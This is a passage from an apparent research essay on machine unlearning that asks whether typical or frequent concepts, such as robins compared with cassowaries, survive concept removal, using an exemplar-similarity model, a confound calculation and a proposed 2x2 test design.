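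Later work on long-tailed data mostly still judges unlearning by comparison with a retrained model. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses Feldman's scores to build easier and harder tests, on the reasoning that models learn atypical examples late and need more steps to unlearn them. In *FaLW*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) deleted sets of pictures in which a few classes supplied most of the examples. Compared with retrained models, the unlearned models forgot too little of the well-represented classes and too much of the poorly represented ones, where the errors were also larger. (One passage of the paper says the poorly represented classes were forgotten too little.) The poorly represented classes were rare only among the deleted pictures, so they could still consist of typical objects.

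### How redundancy could protect the robin

The exemplar model offers a simple explanation for why common things stay. An item's support is its summed similarity to everything in memory. Suppose a robin gets 1 from its own stored pictures and 0.5 from each of 20 similar birds, for a total of 11, while a penguin gets 1 from its own pictures and 0.5 from each of two similar birds, for a total of 2.

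| Support in memory | Robin | Penguin |
|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 11 | 2 |
| After losing its own pictures | 10 | 1 |
| After every stored bird loses 90% of its strength | 1.1 | 0.2 |

Removing a bird's own pictures reduces support for the robin by 9% and for the penguin by half. If recognition needs a support of 0.5, the robin is still recognised even in the bottom row, but the penguin isn't. Typical members get support from more neighbours, which may also be why people with semantic dementia keep their knowledge of typical things longest.

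Redundancy protects the robin only if its neighbours keep what they share with it. A UCE edit to "bird" also weakens sparrows and thrushes, so they can't compensate for the robin's loss. Gradient ascent on many related facts may have a similar effect, which would fit the reversal under GA+KL. Typical members should therefore be well protected against methods that delete examples one by one, but vulnerable to methods that weaken what the examples have in common.

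### Separating typicality from frequency

These two influences can cancel out. Suppose typicality and frequency correlate at 0.5 across birds, and both affect how well a bird survives removal. In standardised units, typicality lowers survival by 0.2 and frequency raises it by 0.4. The correlation a researcher would observe between typicality and survival is

$$-0.2+0.5\times 0.4=0 .$$

The experiment would find no typicality gradient even though typicality had the effect that the hypothesis predicts. If the effect of frequency were slightly stronger, typical birds would seem to survive *better* than atypical ones.

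Residual rates don't solve this problem, because a model may draw two birds equally reliably before removal even though one appeared a hundred times as often in its training data. The test needs birds that are typical but rare in that data, or atypical but common. The frequencies in this table are guesses that a researcher would have to check against the training captions.

| | Common in the training data | Rare in the training data |
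|---|---|---|
| Good example of a bird | Robin | Linnet |
| Poor example of a bird | Chicken | Cassowary |

If removal suppresses typical birds most, chickens and cassowaries should survive. If frequency protects, robins and chickens should survive.

Counting captions that contain the word "chicken" is a poor measure of how strongly a model links chickens to birds, because many of those captions describe food, and their pictures may do little to teach the model what the live bird looks like. Counting how often "chicken" appears near "bird", as Krishnan and colleagues did for countries and capitals, would come closer. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, adds that researchers often confuse rare classes, unusual members of a class, and errors such as wrong labels. If a model can no longer produce a cassowary after concept removal, the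 reason might be that cassowaries are atypical birds, that they were rare in the training data, or that many captions mislabeled them as emus.
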